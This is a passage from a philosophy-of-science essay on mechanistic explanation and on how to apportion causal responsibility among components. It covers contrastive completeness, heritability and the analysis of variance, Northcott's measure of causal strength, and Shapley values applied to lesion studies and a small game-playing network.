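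There must be a limit to how much a premise can be weakened, because "either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" might also be enough for the conclusion. Strevens excludes such premises by requiring cohesion. The different ways a premise could be true must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics, and rocks and sonic booms are not.

Strevens's account relies heavily on this requirement. Suppose that Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that Suzy's throw would also have been enough, so we could apparently leave out Billy's throw and still derive the shattering. To avoid this, Strevens seems to have to say that the two throws are not close neighbours, which is hard to believe if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow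 almost the same path.

Angela Potochnik has a different objection. Biologists use the same equations to describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall in many different species, and they don't seem bothered by how physically different lions hunting zebras are from spiders catching flies. Strevens replies that biologists can treat the details of hunting as a black box and explain the rest. He still thinks that adding those details would deepen the explanation, so he demands more physical detail than his window example suggests.

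### How much detail is enough

Craver proposed in 2007 that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant components, and this standard provoked a related argument about detail. By this standard, he called Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels in the cell's membrane but did not specify the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them.

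Several philosophers, including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice, Arnon Levy and Mazviita Chirimuuta, criticised the view that more relevant detail always makes an explanation better. They argued that leaving details out can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Craver denies ever holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. Ross and Woodward ask how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise.

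Some versions of the mechanists' position are less demanding. Siegel and Craver say that a model must reveal some details of the mechanism, though not necessarily all, to explain the phenomenon, and that this requirement separates explanations from mere redescriptions. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete explanation involves abstraction, because we often have to ignore particulars to identify the organisation that produces a general phenomenon.

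On the other side, *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* defends the principle that adding information always improves an explanation, but allows that omitting details can itself add information, which makes the two sides look less opposed. For example, "Any rock this heavy and this fast would have broken the window" omits the colour of the actual rock but gives information about many more rocks.

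In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan proposed that only relevant details count towards completeness, and that relevance depends on a contrast. On their account, a researcher asks why a neuron does one thing rather than another, instead of asking why it fires. She then looks for differences between the actual mechanism and the one that would have produced the alternative. Details that the two mechanisms share don't count as relevant, however important they are to the neuron.

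But what makes a component relevant to a *contrast*? Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel objected in 2021 that the mechanists had not said. Craver's mutual manipulability was a test of whether a part is relevant to a neuron's firing. It was not a test of whether the part is relevant to the impulse peaking at 30 millivolts rather than higher. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, use this example to set out the repair that Kohár and Krickel proposed:

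1. Identify the mechanism for the neuron's actual impulse, including all its components and their organisation.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a peak above 30 millivolts.
3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the actual mechanism and this similar one, keeping only those that all the mechanisms in step 2 share.

The list is the explanation. The procedure is meant as an ideal that researchers can only approximate. Step 4 keeps the explanation from depending on one arbitrary alternative, since a difference that accounts for a peak of 35 millivolts might be irrelevant to a peak of 70 millivolts.

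On this account, a component must belong to the mechanism to appear in the explanation, but belonging isn't sufficient. A complete answer to "why 30 millivolts rather than more?" may omit most of the neuron's components. The account also allows abstract answers. For example, impulses may pass between two groups of neurons because the groups are synchronised, and listing the individual cells and their connections would add nothing to that answer.

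Requiring the differences to be shared creates a problem, though. A neuron might peak higher because it has more sodium channels, because its potassium channels open later, or because there is more sodium outside the cell. These changes to parts have little in common except that the currents into and out of the cell don't balance until the voltage has passed 30 millivolts. But the voltage stops rising when those currents balance, so citing this shared feature comes close to saying that the peak is higher because it is higher. Siegel and Craver compare such answers to the claim that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue". The researcher would do better to ask a narrower question, such as why this neuron peaks lower than its neighbour, where the answer might be that it has fewer sodium channels.

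### Checking that nothing is missing

Researchers who have settled which details are relevant must still find out whether they have them all. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observes that mechanists require an explanation to include every relevant feature and to have no gaps from start to finish, but do not say how to show that it does. He proposes that researchers build a mathematical model from the components, activities, properties and organisation in their explanation, then run a simulation. If the simulation reproduces the phenomenon, they have evidence that parts like these, working in this way, can produce it.

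A diagram might not be enough to explain how a mechanism behaves. Suppose that three genes form a ring, and that each makes a protein that represses the next gene. As the first protein builds up, it shuts down the second gene, which releases the third, which shuts down the first. Such a ring can make the amounts of protein rise and fall in turn, and Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler, whose work Baetu cites, built one in bacteria in 2000 that did. But the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that the ring will oscillate.

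In a simple model, the amount p of each protein changes at the rate

α / (1 + qⁿ) − p,

where q is the amount of the protein that represses its gene. The number α is the fastest rate at which the gene can make protein, and n measures how sharply repression sets in. The last term is there because the protein breaks down. All the quantities are in convenient units, and the three genes have the same α and n.

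The ring has a steady state in which all three amounts are equal, so that p = α / (1 + pⁿ). If one protein rises slightly above this level, production of the next falls by s times as much, where

s = npⁿ / (1 + pⁿ).

In a ring of three, a small disturbance grows into an oscillation only if s is greater than 2. Since s is always less than n, the steady state is stable whenever n is 1 or 2, no matter how fast the genes make protein. If n is 3, s exceeds 2 when p³ is greater than 2, which requires α to be greater than about 3.8. Two rings with the same diagram can therefore behave differently, and someone who had only the diagram couldn't tell which would oscillate.

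Baetu's proposal calls for quantitative models as a way to test an explanation. This doesn't imply that an explanation without numbers is incomplete. A biologist could describe the ring correctly in words and leave nothing relevant out, although she would have trouble showing this without rates. Simulation isn't the only possible test either, since Elowitz and Leibler also showed in bacteria that such a ring can oscillate.

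Passing the test shows that the described components would be enough, but not that the description includes every component. A model of the body with only one kidney could still regulate the blood. A simulation may also succeed because the modeller has chosen convenient values for rates that nobody has measured. Failure is often more informative, because it shows that researchers have left something out or got something wrong, though not which of the two.

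### Quantities without a ranking

We need to know certain quantities to tell whether the ring will oscillate, but we can't rank its three genes because they are interchangeable. Deleting any one of them breaks the ring and ends the oscillation, so each deletion does the same damage. A biologist who knew only the effects of these deletions would not know that the sharpness of repression matters, or that a ring with all three genes intact might still fail to oscillate.

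If one gene made protein faster than the others, we could rank the genes by their rates, but we couldn't tell from this ranking how much of the oscillation to credit to each.

Some explanations do depend on an ordering of parts, and here too it matters what the ordering measures. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues (2017), who recorded the brain's magnetic activity and modelled it as a network of 90 regions. In each of five frequency bands, they linked regions whose activity was synchronised, and they then ranked the regions by how well connected they were across all five. The regions that are best connected in healthy people had lost the most connectivity in the patients. Patients with lower connectivity in these regions tended to score worse on cognitive tests.

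Krickel and colleagues take the contrast to be why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not, and they answer that patients with deficits have more damage to their best-connected regions. This answer requires ranking regions by their connections, but not saying what share of memory or attention each region supplies. Connections are linked to effects, since removing a well-connected region in computer models harms the network as a whole more than removing a peripheral one. But the evidence from the patients is only correlational, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, and further work is needed to show that losing these connections causes the decline.

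## When an effect can be divided among its causes

The mass of a sandpile can be divided among its grains, but the oscillation of a ring of three genes can't be divided among the genes. We need to know when components have distinct shares of an effect before we ask whether a mechanistic explanation must state them. Elliott Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, approached this problem by comparing two questions that look alike. One is whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and the other is whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment. Physicists can answer the first, but biologists generally think that the second has no answer.

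### Contribution and difference made

Suppose gravity pulls a charged particle downwards with a force of 3 newtons, and a nearby charge pulls it in the same direction with 2 newtons. A physicist gets the first number from Newton's law of gravity and the second from Coulomb's law, then adds them. If we ask how much gravity contributed, the answer is 3 of the 5 newtons. If we ask how much difference gravity made, we imagine the particle without gravity and find that the force drops by 3 newtons. Sober's main point is that these are different questions, which are easy to confuse because they have the same answer for the particle.

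We can sensibly ask how much difference Jane's genes made to her height, but not how many of her centimetres came from them. To answer the first question, we would compare her height with the height she would have reached in the same environment with some other set of genes, though that may be hard to find out. Richard Lewontin had made the same point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), using the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only mixes mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense.

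Sober imagines a world in which the question about Jane would have an answer, because people grow by accumulating "height particles" from their genes or their environment. If each particle adds a centimetre, and Jane got 100 from her genes and 60 from her environment, then her genes contributed 100 of her 160 centimetres. Both causes would add to her height in the same units, just as gravity and electricity both exert forces. Real genes instead affect how a body uses food, and no part of the resulting height comes from the genes alone.

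Physics has cases like Jane's too, and Sober's example is a cannon. How far the ball travels depends on how fast it leaves the barrel and on the angle of the barrel. On flat ground, ignoring air resistance, the distance is

d = v² sin(2θ) / g,

where v is the speed, θ is the angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed makes the ball go four times as far, and raising the barrel from 15 to 45 degrees makes it go twice as far. So we know exactly what difference each change makes, but no number of metres came from the angle. The obstacle in Jane's case is therefore not that biology is messy or that we know too little about genes. (The components of a transformer do have something like a common currency, since they all add to the same residual stream, and a technique called direct logit attribution relies on this.)

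A cause may also make no difference. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson was standing by with a revolver and would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty, yet it made no difference to whether he died. Sober accepts that this sounds paradoxical, but he thinks it stops seeming so once we notice that a cause needn't be necessary for its effect. If we measure the importance of causes only by the difference they make, Holmes's shot scores zero, just as a surgeon who removes one healthy kidney may see no change in the blood.

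### Two tables of plant heights

Farmers can do with plants what nobody can do with Jane, which is to grow the same strain in several environments. Suppose there are two genes, G1 and G2, and two environments, E1 and E2. The plants reach these heights in centimetres:

| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 | 14 |
| G2 | 16 | 20 |

A plant with G2 in E2 is 20 centimetres tall. It would have been 14 centimetres tall with G1 and 16 centimetres tall in E1. Changing the gene therefore reduces its height by 6 centimetres, changing the environment reduces it by 4, and changing both reduces it by 10, which is the sum of the two. The effects are additive because the gene makes the same difference in either environment. We can therefore say that the plant is 10 centimetres taller than a G1 plant in E1, and that 6 of those centimetres are due to the gene and 4 to the environment.

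Now suppose the heights are these:

| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 | 10 |
| G2 | 10 | 20 |

The G2 plant in E2 is again 10 centimetres taller than the G1 plant in E1. Changing either its gene or its environment alone makes it 10 centimetres shorter, so the two credits add up to 20, twice the actual difference. If we start from the G1 plant in E1 instead, changing either factor alone adds nothing, so the credits add up to zero. We could give each factor 5 centimetres, but the table provides no basis for splitting the joint effect that way, so the split would be our decision.

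Sober warns that even when causes are additive, the question of how much each contributed may have no local answer, meaning one that depends only on what happened in the individual case, as the answer for the particle does. In the first table, we divided only the 10 centimetres by which one plant exceeded another. The remaining 10 centimetres are as undivided as Jane's height, because a plant with no genes would have no height, and neither would a plant with no environment.

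Additivity isn't necessary either, as a variation on Lewontin's bricklayers shows. Suppose one man lays 60 bricks in a day and the other lays 40, but each works faster in company. Alone, the first man would have laid only 50. Without the second man, the wall would therefore have had 50 fewer bricks, although he laid 40. Their effects on the wall aren't additive, yet we can say exactly how much each contributed, because we can count the bricks each man laid.

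How much difference a cause makes depends on the alternatives we consider, and so does its ranking. In the first table the gene ranks above the environment, by 6 to 4. Suppose we add a dry environment, E3, in which a G2 plant grows to only 8 centimetres. Compared with E3, E2 adds 12 centimetres, so the environment now ranks above the gene, although the plant itself has not changed. As Sober writes, "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be." The question of how much difference Jane's genes made is therefore vague unless we say which other genes she might have had.

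### Lewontin on the analysis of variance

Biologists who accepted that they couldn't divide up one individual's height asked instead how much of the variation in height across a population was due to variation in genes. They answered with a statistical method, the analysis of variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If each cell of the first table has the same number of plants, the mean height is 15 centimetres and the variance is 13. Plants with G1 average 12 centimetres and plants with G2 average 18, so each group's average is 3 centimetres from the overall mean, and the variance due to genes is 3 squared, or 9. The same calculation for the environment gives 4. The genes' share of the total variance, 9/13 or about 69 per cent, is called the heritability of height in that population.

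This differs from the 60 per cent we get by swapping one factor at a time, because variance squares the differences. Lewontin raised a more fundamental objection, a few years after the psychologist Arthur Jensen had used the high heritability of IQ to argue that better schooling could do little about differences in test scores. Lewontin replied that researchers using the analysis of variance had replaced the original question with another "almost without noticing it". The new question is about how individuals deviate from a particular population's average, and its answer holds only for that population's mixture of genes and environments.

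In the second table, the shares of the variance depend heavily on the mixture of genes and environments, even though the plants respond to genes and soil in the same way in every field. With equal numbers of plants in each cell, the variance is 18.75, and the genes, the environment and their interaction each account for a third. If a farmer plants everything in E1, all the plants are 10 centimetres tall and the genes account for no variation. If she plants everything in E2, the genes account for all the variation.

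Jensen explained genetic variance as the amount of variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin showed that this is wrong too, since keeping the environment the same can increase the variation. In the second table, planting everything in E2 raises the variance from 18.75 to 25, because E2 is where the genes differ in their effects.

A high heritability can also conceal what causes a trait. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they turn away earn less. The analysis would show only that economic success is heritable. A trait with a heritability of 100 per cent may still change completely when the environment changes, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated.

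Lewontin thought biologists should instead study the norm of reaction, which records what each genotype produces in each environment. Our two tables are very small norms of reaction. Real ones are hard to measure, and for complex human traits it is impossible, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. But in fruit flies, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had measured how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so a chromosome that did better than another at one temperature did worse at a different one. Lewontin allowed one exception to his critique. When effects are additive over the whole range of genes and environments, the analysis of variance reveals how the causes work, because the mixture no longer alters the difference each one makes.

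Lu and Bourrat (2022) state this exception more exactly in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*. They ask how much the variance would fall if someone intervened to give every plant the same gene. In their additive example, the heritability is 60 per cent, and the variance falls by 60 per cent whichever gene everyone gets. In an example with interaction, the heritability is about 50 per cent, but the variance falls by 66 per cent if everyone gets one gene and by 34 per cent if everyone gets the other. The heritability is the average of these two figures, but as Lu and Bourrat point out, it doesn't describe the effect of either intervention.

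They also defend the method against Lewontin's complaint that one can apply it without knowing anything about what the genes do. They reply that the method was meant to find the causes of variation, so this is a fault only if we expect it to reveal a mechanism. That seems right, and it matters for mechanistic explanation because a biologist could calculate that genes account for 69 per cent of the variation in a field without knowing anything about how the plants grow.

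### Northcott's measure of causal strength

Robert Northcott extended Lewontin's critique and proposed a replacement. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008), he defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same. This is close to Woodward's difference between two interventions, and it is what we calculated when we swapped one gene for another.

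On this measure, which cause is stronger depends on the changes being compared, and Northcott thinks that is a virtue. A farmer wants taller plants and can afford only one improvement. If a new mix of fertilisers would add 7.5 units to the average height and a new mix of breeds 2.5, she should buy the fertilisers. If a different supplier offers fertilisers that would add 3 units and breeds that would add 5, she should buy the breeds. Her field is the same in both cases, so an analysis of variance on her present plants would rank fertiliser and breed the same way each time, and the ranking would be wrong in one of the cases.

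An earlier paper, *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott 2006), gives a more extreme case. A farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse alone would raise it to 6, and a new strain alone would raise it to 8, but the two together would lower it to 2. If she can afford only one, she should buy the new strain. But the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, so the analysis of variance attributes no effect to the strain but some effect to the greenhouse.

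This is a little unfair to the statisticians. In the same table the interaction accounts for 80 per cent of the variation, and anyone who saw that figure would know not to trust the averages. Northcott concedes that no one would follow the method so blindly, but argues that a good definition of causal strength shouldn't need common sense to correct it.

Northcott also disagrees with Sober, who concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott thinks one formula covers them all and only the comparison changes. In one of his examples, a corn plant is 145 centimetres tall. Its genes contribute 145 centimetres compared with having no genes, and its environment contributes the same compared with having no environment. But compared with the other available strains and fertilisers, its genes contribute 7.5 centimetres and its fertiliser 45. So biologists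 can say both that genes and environment are equally indispensable and that fertiliser matters more than genes in this cornfield.

Genes and environment each get credit for the plant's full height, which may seem odd. Northcott answers that we shouldn't add the two figures. To find the causes' joint strength, we should compare the plant with one that lacks both, which again gives 145 centimetres, so the causes never get credit for more than the total effect. This is a good answer, but it means giving up the idea that a cause's strength is its share of the effect.

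Northcott treats Holmes and Watson in the same way. Let 1 stand for Moriarty's death and 0 for his survival. The strength of Holmes's shot is 1 − 0 = 1 compared with nobody shooting, and 1 − 1 = 0 compared with Watson shooting instead. To get the first result, we have to suppose that Holmes doesn't fire and that Watson, who would have fired, doesn't either. Northcott admits that this isn't the usual way to interpret "if Holmes had not shot".

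His formula is a good account of difference made, but it doesn't remove the need for Sober's distinction. The bricklayer who laid 40 bricks made a difference of 50, and we can establish the 40 without choosing a comparison. For the particle, the contribution and the difference are equal, so a formula for one gives the right number for the other, but it may not do so in other cases.

### Responsibility for a cancer

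Courts often have to apportion responsibility even when the causes interact. Suppose a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a way to divide the responsibility, using figures from a Norwegian study. The risk of lung cancer was 0.12 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent for those who only smoked, 0.67 per cent for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51 per cent for those with both exposures.

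Lawyers commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for a given cause. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and nothing else explains the differences in risk, then about 85 per cent of the cancers among people with both exposures wouldn't have happened without smoking, and about 79 per cent wouldn't have happened without asbestos. These shares add up to 164 per cent, for the same reason that the credits in the second plant table added up to too much.

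Luo and colleagues therefore consider the different ways a worker might have come to have cancer, and divide responsibility between the two exposures in each case. If he needed both exposures to get cancer, or if either would have been enough, each exposure gets half the responsibility. If only one mattered, it gets all of it. If he would have got cancer anyway, neither gets any. They then average these shares over the possibilities, weighting each possibility by how probable it is given that he has cancer.

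Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same man without smoking, so nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Needing both exposures accounts for somewhere between 67 and 79 per cent of the cases. With the equal-split rule, though, the unknown part cancels out, and smoking's share is

(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77 per cent.

Asbestos gets 45.57 per cent, and the remaining 2.66 per cent goes to the background risk. Smoking's share is the average of what smoking adds to the risk when it comes first and what it adds when asbestos is already present, divided by the total risk. This is a simple case of a Shapley value.

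The shares now add up to 100 per cent, but only because the rule requires it. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that is harsher on employers. It assigns asbestos 60 per cent of the responsibility when both exposures were needed to cause the disease, and 20 per cent even when only smoking mattered. With the same data, asbestos's share is now 56 to 57 per cent and smoking's is 40 to 41 per cent, which reverses their ranking. The second rule includes a judgement about blame that a court might have good reasons to make, but the medical facts are the same under either rule.

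Different rules for dividing an effect can sometimes rank its causes in the same order. When Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4 per cent, all four of their rules assigned asbestos a larger share than smoking, including one designed to assign more to smoking. If asbestos alone is nearly as dangerous as both exposures together, there is little joint effect to divide.

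### Specificity and stability

Causes can differ in importance even when removing any one of them would do the same damage. A cell needs both DNA and much other machinery to make a protein, and without either it would make none. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) asks why geneticists single out genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, and whether this is just bias. Part of his answer is to look at which causes actually vary in the population under study and so account for the differences in it. He also argues that DNA is a specific cause, meaning that different changes to its sequence can produce many different proteins, whereas many other changes in the cell only speed up production or stop it.

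Woodward has discussed specificity too, along with stability, which is how far a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. In the first plant table, the gene's effect is stable because it adds 6 centimetres in either environment. In the second, it adds 10 centimetres in E2 and nothing in E1. For a plant in E2, the gene in the second table therefore makes a larger difference but is a less stable cause. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes attempts to find such properties in the causes scientists cite in exemplary explanations.

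Ranking causes by specificity still requires choosing a comparison. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, propose a measure based on information theory and show that specificity isn't well defined until we say how probable each state of the cause is. A dimmer with ten settings gives finer control over a lamp than an on-off switch, but if people only ever turn it fully up or fully down, it is no more specific than the switch over the settings they use.

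## Scoring components by removing them in combination

Neuroscientists often silence one part of a brain, measure what the animal can no longer do, and attribute the lost ability to that part. This method is misleading whenever other parts can take over, as one kidney can when the other is removed.

### A gate, a signal and a spare

Three parts are enough to show the problem. C is a gate, and A and B are signal sources. Normally A sends the signal through the gate while B stays idle, and B takes over only if A fails. The output is 1 when C and at least one of A and B are present, and 0 otherwise.

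If we remove A, B takes over and the output is still 1, so A scores 0. Removing B doesn't change the output either, so B also scores 0. Removing C stops the output, so C scores 1. A contributes to the output when nothing has been removed, yet it gets the same score as a part with no connections. The scores also happen to add up to 1, the whole output, so checking the total would not reveal that A's contribution is missing.

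If we instead add a single part to an empty system, the output stays at 0 whichever part we choose, so even the gate scores 0. Neither procedure compares C alone with C and A together, which is where A makes a difference.

Removing every part of a larger system in turn doesn't solve this. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, discuss an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a microprocessor and disabled each transistor to see which video games would still start. Disabling certain transistors stopped particular games, but Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading", because a transistor performs some simple function and isn't specific to any game. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that researchers should remove parts in combination. That would better show which transistors a game depends on, but it only partly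 answers the complaint, which was about what transistors do. Even a carefully computed score for a transistor's contribution to starting a game won't show that the transistor helps to add two numbers.

### Averaging over every order

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. Applied to a system, it works as follows. The parts join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If there are n parts, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, then the value of part i is

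φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of parts that come before i in each order.

Our three parts can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Part that turns the output on |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C turns the output on in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. A and B each turn it on in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

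Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that together single out this way of dividing credit:

1. The values add up to the output with every part present minus the output with none.
2. A part that never changes the output, whichever other parts are present, gets 0.
3. Two parts that always add the same amount to the same group of other parts get equal values.
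4. If we combine two measures of output, for instance by averaging over two tasks, the values combine in the same way.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms, so this one is much better justified than scoring by single removals. But that justification will persuade only people who accept the axioms, and the third is more questionable than it looks.

An equivalent calculation makes the rule's assumptions easier to see. A and C together produce an output of 1 that neither produces alone, and so do B and C. These add up to 2, but the output with all three is only 1, so we subtract 1 for the three together. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the parts involved, so A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. As with the plants in the second table of heights, the measurements don't require an equal split.

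The other drawback is the number of experiments required. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 3 parts have 8, 19 parts have 524,288, and 51 parts have more than two quadrillion. Biologists can hardly ever perform all the experiments, according to *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, which discusses the problem for genes. But because the value is an average, researchers can estimate it from a random sample of orders. With 1,000 random orders, an estimate of C's value would fall within about 0.03 of the true value, 2/3, about 95% of the time.

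### Why A and B score the same

The Shapley value corrects one mistake, since A no longer scores 0. But B scores the same as A, even though B is idle and A is active. The third axiom requires this. Neither A nor B produces anything without C, and either one produces 1 with it, so swapping their names wouldn't change the output of any combination. Any other score that depends only on these outputs, and not on the parts' names, will also be the same for A and B. Further removals can't distinguish them, because we have already used all eight combinations.

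An engineer deciding which parts to protect could reasonably score A and B equally, since the system can rely on either. But a system that works differently can have the same scores. Suppose that in a second system A and B both send the signal all the time, as two healthy kidneys both filter blood. Its output matches the first system's for every combination of parts, so its scores are also 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Yet only the first system contains something that detects A's failure and switches B on. An explanation of the first system that left out this switching would have a serious gap, which the scores would not help us find.

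To tell the two systems apart, we have to look at what A and B do when everything is present. We could also remove A while keeping B idle, as it actually was, and the output would drop to 0. A variable held at its actual value in this way is called a witness.

Measuring how parts interact helps a little. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) treat two parts as one, find its Shapley value, and subtract the value each part has when the other is missing. For A and B the result is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, which is negative because they overlap. For A and C it is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is positive because they achieve more together than separately. These results show that A and B can replace each other and that A works with C, which the ranking didn't show. But the result for B and C is also 1/2, so we still can't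 tell which of A and B is the spare.

Frye and colleagues propose dropping the third axiom. Their method scores a model's inputs rather than its parts, and it gives some orders more weight than others. One version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. In our system, whether A works determines whether B switches on, so A would have to come before B. That leaves three orders, and the values become 1/3 for A, 0 for B and 2/3 for C, which seems right.

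However, Frye and colleagues also describe a version that favours immediate causes over earlier ones. B then comes before A, and the values are 0 for A and 1/3 for B. So the same causal knowledge, which we must have before we start, supports two opposite rankings. The choice of ordering also affected the results for a network that Frye and colleagues trained to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any input once they required age, sex, native country and race to come before factors such as occupation and marital status.

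### From lesioned cats to yeast genes

Neuroscientists had a practical reason to study combinations of lesions. In 1966, James Sprague reported that one brain lesion in cats could disrupt a behaviour and a second could partly or completely restore it. Someone who made only the first lesion would conclude that the behaviour required that region. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems require a more rigorous analysis using multiple lesions.

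A year later, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Researchers disable many combinations of parts, measure performance each time, and compute each part's Shapley value from the results. Keinan and colleagues applied the method to a model of the neurons that control lamprey swimming, and to experiments in which researchers had temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) acknowledged that the early versions needed the performance for every combination, or an approximation of it.

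Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments on *C. elegans* in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and watched how well the worms moved towards various chemicals. The data covered only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs, so they estimated the rest with a statistical model. The ASE pair was the most important for all four chemicals they report, which agreed with the original study. The ASH pair had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. This made sense, since experiments after the original study had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

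They also studied five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light, using 21 of the 32 combinations. They summarised survival, as a fraction of normal, with the formula

RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1),

where each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if someone has deleted it. (The fifth gene had too little effect to include.) Without RAD18 there is no repair at all. Without REV3 the formula still gives 0.17 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.39. REV3 codes for an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, and the proteins from RAD24 and ELG1 seem to help load such enzymes onto it. Since RAD24 and ELG1 are useful even without REV3, Kaufman and colleagues inferred that there is probably another copying enzyme for them to load.

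This is a good example of how removing parts in combination can lead to a hypothesis about a mechanism, but the hypothesis came from looking at what happens when one particular gene is missing. The formula gives RAD18, REV3, RAD24 and ELG1 Shapley values of roughly 42, 25, 19 and 14 per cent, and nobody could have inferred a missing enzyme from those numbers.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

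Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted to test the method on a network small enough to analyze thoroughly. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of networks and keeps the best, to produce one that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It had 19 neurons and 51 links. Twelve of the neurons received compressed information from two frames of the game, and six represented the available actions. The network was a weak player even by the standards of the time, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

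They first removed each neuron and each link separately and had each damaged network play 512 trials of 16 games. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and another 1,000 of the links, which meant testing about 70,000 combinations.

Removing neuron 0 on its own made almost no difference, but removing just one of its 11 links, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than removing any other link. Neuron 0 and its loop both ranked first by Shapley value. A link into neuron 0 from an input neuron labelled −4 had a large negative Shapley value, although removing that link alone changed nothing.

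Fakhar and Hilgetag then recorded the neurons' activity and worked out why. Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input −4 excites it and the loop inhibits it, so the intact network usually produces one of the other actions. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. If the link from −4 is also missing, nothing excites neuron 0 and the network plays normally again, which is the same pattern as in Sprague's cats.

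To see where the scores come from, we can count normal play as 1 and freezing as 0, and ignore the rest of the network. With neither link, the network plays normally. Adding the loop first changes nothing, but adding it after the link from −4 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the loop's value is the average of these changes, 1/2. Adding the link from −4 first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −1/2. The two values sum to zero because the network plays equally well with both links or with neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have removed the harmful link, but instead added a loop to counteract it. The top-ranked link is therefore useful only because another link does harm, and a list of links ranked by score doesn't show that relationship.

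The explanation works better for the links than for neuron 0. Removing neuron 0 cuts both the loop and the link from −4, so its removal never causes the freezing. It is therefore unclear why neuron 0 should rank first among the neurons.

Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a Shapley value of 80 as about 23 per cent of the network's 337 points. Shapley values add up to the intact network's score minus its score with every part removed, so this percentage is exact only if the network scores zero with every part removed. It might well score something, since the intact network still scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game.

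The second reason is that Shapley values depend heavily on badly damaged networks. When neurons are added in random order, each one joins, on average, when half of the other 18 are missing. It may behave quite differently in such a network than it ever does in the intact one. Craver and colleagues added their matching condition to rule out evidence of this kind. Frye and colleagues raise a similar problem about inputs, where mixing features from different people can produce impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married.

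### Activity and contribution

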